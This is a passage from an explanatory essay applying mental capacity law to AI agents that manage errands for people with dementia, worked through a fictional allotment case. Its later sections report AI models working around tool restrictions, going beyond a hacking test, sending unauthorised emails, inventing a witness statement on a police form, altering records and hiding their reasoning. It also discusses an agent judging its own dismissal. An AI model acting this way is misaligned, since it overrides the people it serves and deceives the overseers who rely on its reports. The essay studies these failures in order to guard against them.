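### Ava's case

In October 2026 the Irish Supreme Court examined some of the Act's key provisions in *CNB*, a case about a woman the court called Ava. According to Irish Legal News' case report *Supreme Court*, she was born in 1996 and has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. When she left wardship, the High Court gave a representative from an official panel power over her welfare, property and affairs. Ava had wanted her father to have that role. Her half-sister, who had hoped to make the welfare decisions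 herself, appealed.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) sets out her two grounds. She argued that Ava had needed her own lawyer, because the solicitor took instructions only from the official who managed Ava's affairs. She also argued that the order was too broad, because it handed over two whole areas of Ava's life without identifying individual decisions.

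Ms Justice Hyland held that Ava did not need separate representation, but that the official had to make sure the court knew what Ava wanted, as far as anyone could find out. The Supreme Court found that the High Court had misapplied the Act in appointing the representative, and ordered a new hearing. Hyland blamed "a failure properly to implement the statutory obligations", not the system of representation.

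The Act's wording supports the complaint about breadth. Under section 38, a court may appoint a representative only for decisions "specified in the order". The court must keep the representative's powers as limited in scope and duration as is necessary, and may appoint different people for different decisions. "Personal welfare", like "property and financial affairs" in England, is a whole category of decisions, and it gives a representative little idea of what Ava can still decide for herself. A setting that lets an agent "manage Mum's affairs" gives the agent just as little idea of what Mum can still decide.

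### An assistant that also runs the errands

An AI agent cannot hold any of the Irish roles. For example, section 10, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Decision-making assistance agreement*, requires a decision-making assistant to be another person aged 18 or over. But of these roles, the assistant's is closest to what an agent can do well. Obtaining information, explaining it and carrying out the decision would be similar to what the agent that books Mrs Pryce's taxis already does. She could also end the arrangement at any time, as a person who appoints an assistant can.

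The other two roles fit less well. A co-decision-maker can refuse to go along with a choice that is likely to cause serious harm, so an agent in that role could veto Mrs Pryce's decisions. A false alarm could then block her decision instead of only leading to an unnecessary question. A representative decides on the person's behalf, so an agent in that role would raise the same problems as an AI proxy.

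An agent can drift from the first role into the third without anyone changing its settings. It starts by explaining three energy tariffs to Mrs Pryce, then recommends one to save her time, and by autumn it is sending her only one tariff, with a "yes" button. Irish co-decision-makers must promptly tell the Decision Support Service, which supervises them, if they believe the person's capacity has deteriorated or improved enough to make the arrangement unsuitable. Mrs Pryce could agree to a similar rule while she is well enough, so that the agent tells her daughter if Mrs Pryce hasn't turned down any suggestions since August.

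## How would an AI agent apply the tests to an actual decision?

The following case is fictional. Mrs Dunn is 79 and has kept the same allotment, a rented vegetable plot, for forty years. Two summers ago she told her AI agent to book a taxi there every Wednesday at one and another to bring her home at five. She has since developed vascular dementia. Twice this autumn she could not find her way from her plot to the gate, and another gardener had to bring her out.

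On Friday her son Neil, who holds her lasting power of attorney for money and welfare, tells the agent to stop booking the taxi. An hour later she tells it to carry on.

For two years the agent rightly booked the taxi without considering her capacity, because nobody had reason to doubt it. Now there is a reason, and the agent has two conflicting instructions. Neil's welfare power covers only decisions his mother cannot make, so whose instruction counts depends on whether she can make this one. If the agent simply obeyed the latest instruction, or always obeyed the attorney, it would skip that question.

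### The procedure in eleven steps

The section numbers refer to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*.

1. Name the decision (sections 2 and 3). Neil thinks the question is whether his mother is safe to go out. She thinks it is whether to give up her allotment. The agent can draft something narrower, such as "whether to go to the allotment alone on Wednesday afternoons this winter", and list the relevant information, including what happened on the two evenings and what she would lose by staying at home. It must leave the final wording to a person, because the wording can change the finding, as it did for JB.

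2. Look for a standing instruction that she gave with capacity (section 4(6)). The agent finds her original message, "Allotment every Wednesday, rain or shine." She wrote it before she had ever got lost, so it is good evidence of what she wants but doesn't settle what should happen now. Neil has said that the trips are dangerous, but not that she is unable to decide about them. The agent therefore leaves Wednesday's booking in place and tells him why. It may not cancel on his word alone.

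3. Help her decide for herself (section 1(3)). At ten in the morning, her best time, the agent shows her a map of the site and explains the problem in short sentences. She turns down a morning trip because "they put the kettle on at two", but agrees that this week the taxi can fetch her at half past three, before dark. If she also showed that she understood the risk, the agent could go on booking and the procedure would end here. It may reword the explanation, but it may not keep asking until she gives a different answer.

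4. Pass any real doubt to a human assessor (sections 1(2), 2 and 3). When the agent asks what she would do if she got lost again, she says that Frank would come and find her. Frank was her husband, and he died in 2019. The agent reports her exact words, without a score or a conclusion. Section 11 would let Neil act on his own reasonable belief that she lacks capacity, but he is one side of the disagreement, so he agrees to ask her memory clinic. A nurse meets her at the plot the following Wednesday. She finds that Mrs Dunn can decide what to grow and whom to see, but that because of her dementia she cannot weigh the risk of being there alone at dusk. She keeps relying on Frank.

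5. Ask whether the decision can wait (section 4(3)). Mrs Dunn expects Frank in the mornings too, so a better time of day would not help, and the nurse does not think she will improve. The agent can tell Neil that the taxi firm accepts cancellations until noon on the day. It must not let the question drift from week to week, because that would amount to deciding that nothing should change.

6. Gather her past and present wishes, and help her take part (section 4(4) and (6)). The agent finds seed orders from every January and a letter from 2011 opposing the council's plan to close the site. It quotes them with their dates and adds what she said this week. It has no record of how she behaves when she gets there, so the nurse has to supply that. She reports that Mrs Dunn named everything in the ground and corrected her about the leeks.

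7. Consult the people who know her (section 4(7)). Neil chooses whom to ask, and the agent sends the messages he approves. Mr Sowden, who has the next plot, doesn't know about the dementia, so the message to him asks only what usually happens on Wednesdays. He replies that in winter everyone else leaves at about four. Both times, she had been waiting alone for the five o'clock taxi and had gone looking for the gate in the dark. The agent's own booking, which she had chosen in summer, was part of the problem.

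8. List the options from least to most restrictive (section 1(6)). The agent's draft has the same trip, a morning trip, an afternoon trip with a companion, a tracker that shows Neil where she is, and no trip. It may add options but not remove any, and it must check that each one exists. Mr Sowden, for example, has to agree to be the companion. The order needs a person's judgment too. Mrs Dunn calls the tracker a dog tag and enjoys Mr Sowden's company, but a more private woman might find the tracker less intrusive.

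9. Have an accountable person decide (section 4(9)). Neil keeps the Wednesday afternoons, moves the taxi home to half past three until the end of March, and accepts Mr Sowden's offer to walk her to the gate. The agent may change the bookings once he has decided. It must not set a deadline after which its own preferred option takes effect.

10. Record the decision. The Act does not require this, but in the Code of Practice the Department for Constitutional Affairs tells staff to record how they reached the decision, their reasons, whom they consulted and which factors they considered. Relatives may find a similar record useful for major decisions. Anyone who departs from the person's written statement must record why, and Neil has changed the trip that his mother's message described. The agent can fill in the dates and attach the messages, but he has to write the reasons.

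11. Set a review date. Under the Code, people who repeat the same action should regularly review whether it is still in the person's best interests. Neil chooses the end of January, or sooner if she gets lost, refuses to go or loses her companion. The agent can remind him. If he doesn't answer, it should not let the booking lapse, because that would impose the most restrictive option without anyone choosing it. Neil agrees in advance that the trips will continue for one more week while the agent contacts his sister.

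These steps do not allow the agent to cancel just because Neil told it to, or to rely indefinitely on a message from two summers ago. But they do not determine whether Mrs Dunn can weigh the danger, or how much danger is acceptable so that she can have tea with her friends. Another nurse might have reached a different finding, and Neil could reasonably have chosen the morning trip.

Official guidance has the same limit. In one of the Code's examples, Martina, an elderly woman with dementia, is neglecting herself and has got lost in the street several times. Her daughter, who is her welfare attorney, assumes Martina should move into a care home. The Department for Constitutional Affairs explains that someone must first assess Martina's capacity. If she lacks it, her daughter must consider her wishes, her carers' views and less restrictive alternatives such as more help at home or a day centre,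 but the example doesn't say where Martina should live.

### An urgent medical call

Suppose Mr Sowden finds Mrs Dunn on the path with a deep cut to her head. She takes blood-thinning tablets, so the bleeding could be dangerous. She tells the agent through her phone to forget the ambulance and send the taxi.

The agent should call 999 at once. The call does not force any treatment on her, because the crew can assess whether she is able to refuse it, and must respect her refusal if she is. The agent can skip most of the eleven steps, because the Code accepts that there may be no time to examine every factor in an emergency, although the decision must still be in the person's best interests.

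The agent should send the crew her list of medicines, Neil's number and any advance decision she has made. The agent cannot consent to or refuse treatment, and the doctor has to judge whether the advance decision applies to this injury.

An agent can also change what a doctor must consider. In another of the Code's examples, Mrs Prior reaches hospital unconscious after a mugging, without identification. A doctor gives her an urgent blood transfusion, and her relatives later say she would have refused it because of her beliefs. The Department for Constitutional Affairs considers him protected from liability because he could not have known this. If an agent had sent him her signed refusal, he would have had to consider it. But if the agent had sent a mistaken summary, he might have withheld blood from a woman who wanted it. The agent should therefore send the document itself and let the doctor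 interpret it.

### Relatives who disagree

Suppose instead that Mrs Dunn appointed both Neil and his sister Carol as her attorneys. After the nurse's assessment, Carol wants the trips to continue, but Neil wants them to stop.

Section 10 lets a person appoint attorneys *jointly*, so that they must agree, or *jointly and severally*, so that either can act alone. If the appointment is joint, neither Neil nor Carol can instruct the agent without the other. If either can act alone, the agent has two valid but contradictory instructions. If it followed the most recent one, Mrs Dunn's Wednesdays could change each time Neil or Carol contacted it. It would be safer for the agent to keep to the last arrangement that both attorneys accepted, unless someone is in immediate danger, and to tell both of them that it is doing so.

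The Code gives more guidance on how to settle the argument. Everyone should go through the checklist together, including Mrs Dunn as far as she is able. When relatives disagree, the decision-maker should consider how long each has known the person and what their relationship is. Someone who stands to inherit may still have a right to be heard, but that interest must not influence the decision too much. If talking fails, the family can try an advocate, a second opinion, a case conference, mediation or a formal complaint, and finally the Court of Protection.

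The agent can find a date for the meeting and send everyone the same documents, but it must not decide by counting votes. Even if Neil and Carol agree to stop the trips for the sake of peace, the Department for Constitutional Affairs points out that an agreement might not be in the person's best interests. In the Code's example, a brother and sister agree to keep their father's house for as long as he enjoys visiting it. Neil and Carol may instead need a judge, and the agent cannot replace one, however it is configured.

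### When she objects to the agent

Suppose Mrs Dunn is happy with the taxi but says, "I don't want that machine booking anything." The decision is now whether to use the agent at all. If she has capacity to make that decision, she can dismiss the agent, and Neil cannot insist on keeping it on the grounds that it saves him time.

The agent should not assess her capacity for this decision or try to change her mind, because it would be judging its own dismissal and its provider would lose a subscription. It should stop taking new actions and give Neil a list of what is due, such as Wednesday's taxi, a prescription delivery and the gas bill, so that dismissing the agent doesn't leave her without her tablets.

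If Mrs Dunn lacks capacity to decide about the agent, Neil has to decide, and her objection is one of the present wishes he must consider. He should ask what she dislikes. If it is the voice in her kitchen, he could use the agent from his own computer, with her knowledge. If she dislikes having a machine arrange her life at all, using it from his computer would not answer her objection. The taxi firm may also be willing to take a regular booking from Neil over the phone, so that she could still get to her allotment without the agent.

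### Does an agent stop when its authority ends?

The procedure depends on an agent stopping when it reaches a limit. The report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. In tests and internal use, Anthropic's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. They also reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their tool for fetching web pages.

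In cases like these, the model often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. If Neil removed his mother's card from the taxi account, an agent trained to complete bookings might ring the firm and arrange for her to pay the driver in cash. It would be carrying out her instruction, but Neil's decision would have no effect.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives no number of incidents or transcripts, and no share of test runs. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report how common the behaviour is.

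Other figures vary widely with the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute set for Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. But the testers had asked it to break into a simulated network, and it had internet access and lacked its usual cyber safeguards, so the task was very different from booking a taxi. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

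That is reassuring for one person, but less so for a provider. If 100,000 people each had an agent that took forty actions a day, with one response per action, a rate of 0.01% would mean 400 workarounds a day. Many would be harmless. The true rate might be much lower, or it might be higher because a monitor can miss some workarounds.

Knowing about possible harm may not stop a model either. After earlier incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In some of the original incidents, though, models had tried to stop. Anthropic also thinks models are unlikely to take such offensive actions when nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack.

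Smaller oversteps are probably the more relevant risk for Mrs Dunn. According to Rijo, the review behind the October report also covered tests that gave Claude internet access to grade it on real-world tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission and, in rare cases, sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Such an email could reveal Mrs Dunn's dementia to the allotment society.

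A developer should therefore enforce the limits outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that labels actions as allowed or suspicious, used to catch models trying to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. Mrs Dunn's taxi account could similarly reject any booking without a current authorisation from her or Neil, whatever the agent had concluded. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report, but that the company suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm the tooling was reliable.

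An abrupt stop can also be dangerous. If Neil withdraws the agent's authority at two o'clock on a Wednesday, his mother will already be at the allotment. Blocking all further action would cancel her taxi home and leave her waiting after dark. When the authority ends, the system should let the agent finish the return journey but not start another trip.

### A complete record of a decision nobody considered

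An agent that stays within its authority could still fill in all eleven steps without following them. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents follow the section 4 checklist, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic hid hints in test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Much stronger models have replaced both, but the experiment shows why a sensible explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its recommendation. An agent might recommend stopping Mrs Dunn's trips because of her diagnosis, but write a persuasive explanation that gives the weather as the reason.

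Records can be false as well as incomplete. In test scenarios described by Anthropic, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. The company presents these as examples that can help developers measure similar failures, so they don't show how often an ordinary agent would do the same. Monitoring of the earlier model found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of responses.

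In one of the October cases, which is a closer parallel, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police force's form for information about a homicide. The model had seen nobody, but it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). An agent could similarly invent a neighbour's opinion to fill an empty box marked "views of people consulted".

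Suppose Mrs Dunn's record includes the entry, "Mr Sowden consulted; he supports an afternoon trip." Neil can check this by opening Mr Sowden's message, which the record should include in full, but he can't tell from it whether the message affected the agent's recommendation. A developer could test this by running the case again with one fact changed, so that Mr Sowden says she is miserable there and asks to go home. One unchanged recommendation would prove little, because other considerations might outweigh his view. But if reversing neighbours' views or the person's wishes hardly ever changed the recommendation across several hundred invented cases, the agent would not be considering either of them in any useful sense.

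People also complete forms without thinking. RW's hospital had his attorney's name in its notes for two weeks and did not ring her. An agent could make this worse by producing a tidy record in seconds, which would give Neil less reason to pick up the phone. The agent should leave a box empty until someone has done the step it records, and write "not known" where nobody knows the answer.

Neil should also write his reasons before he sees any draft from the agent. He may discover while writing that he doesn't yet have a reasonable belief of his own. His entry for the allotment can be as short as "She'd miss the tea if she went in the morning. At half past three it's still light, and Mr Sowden will see her to the gate."
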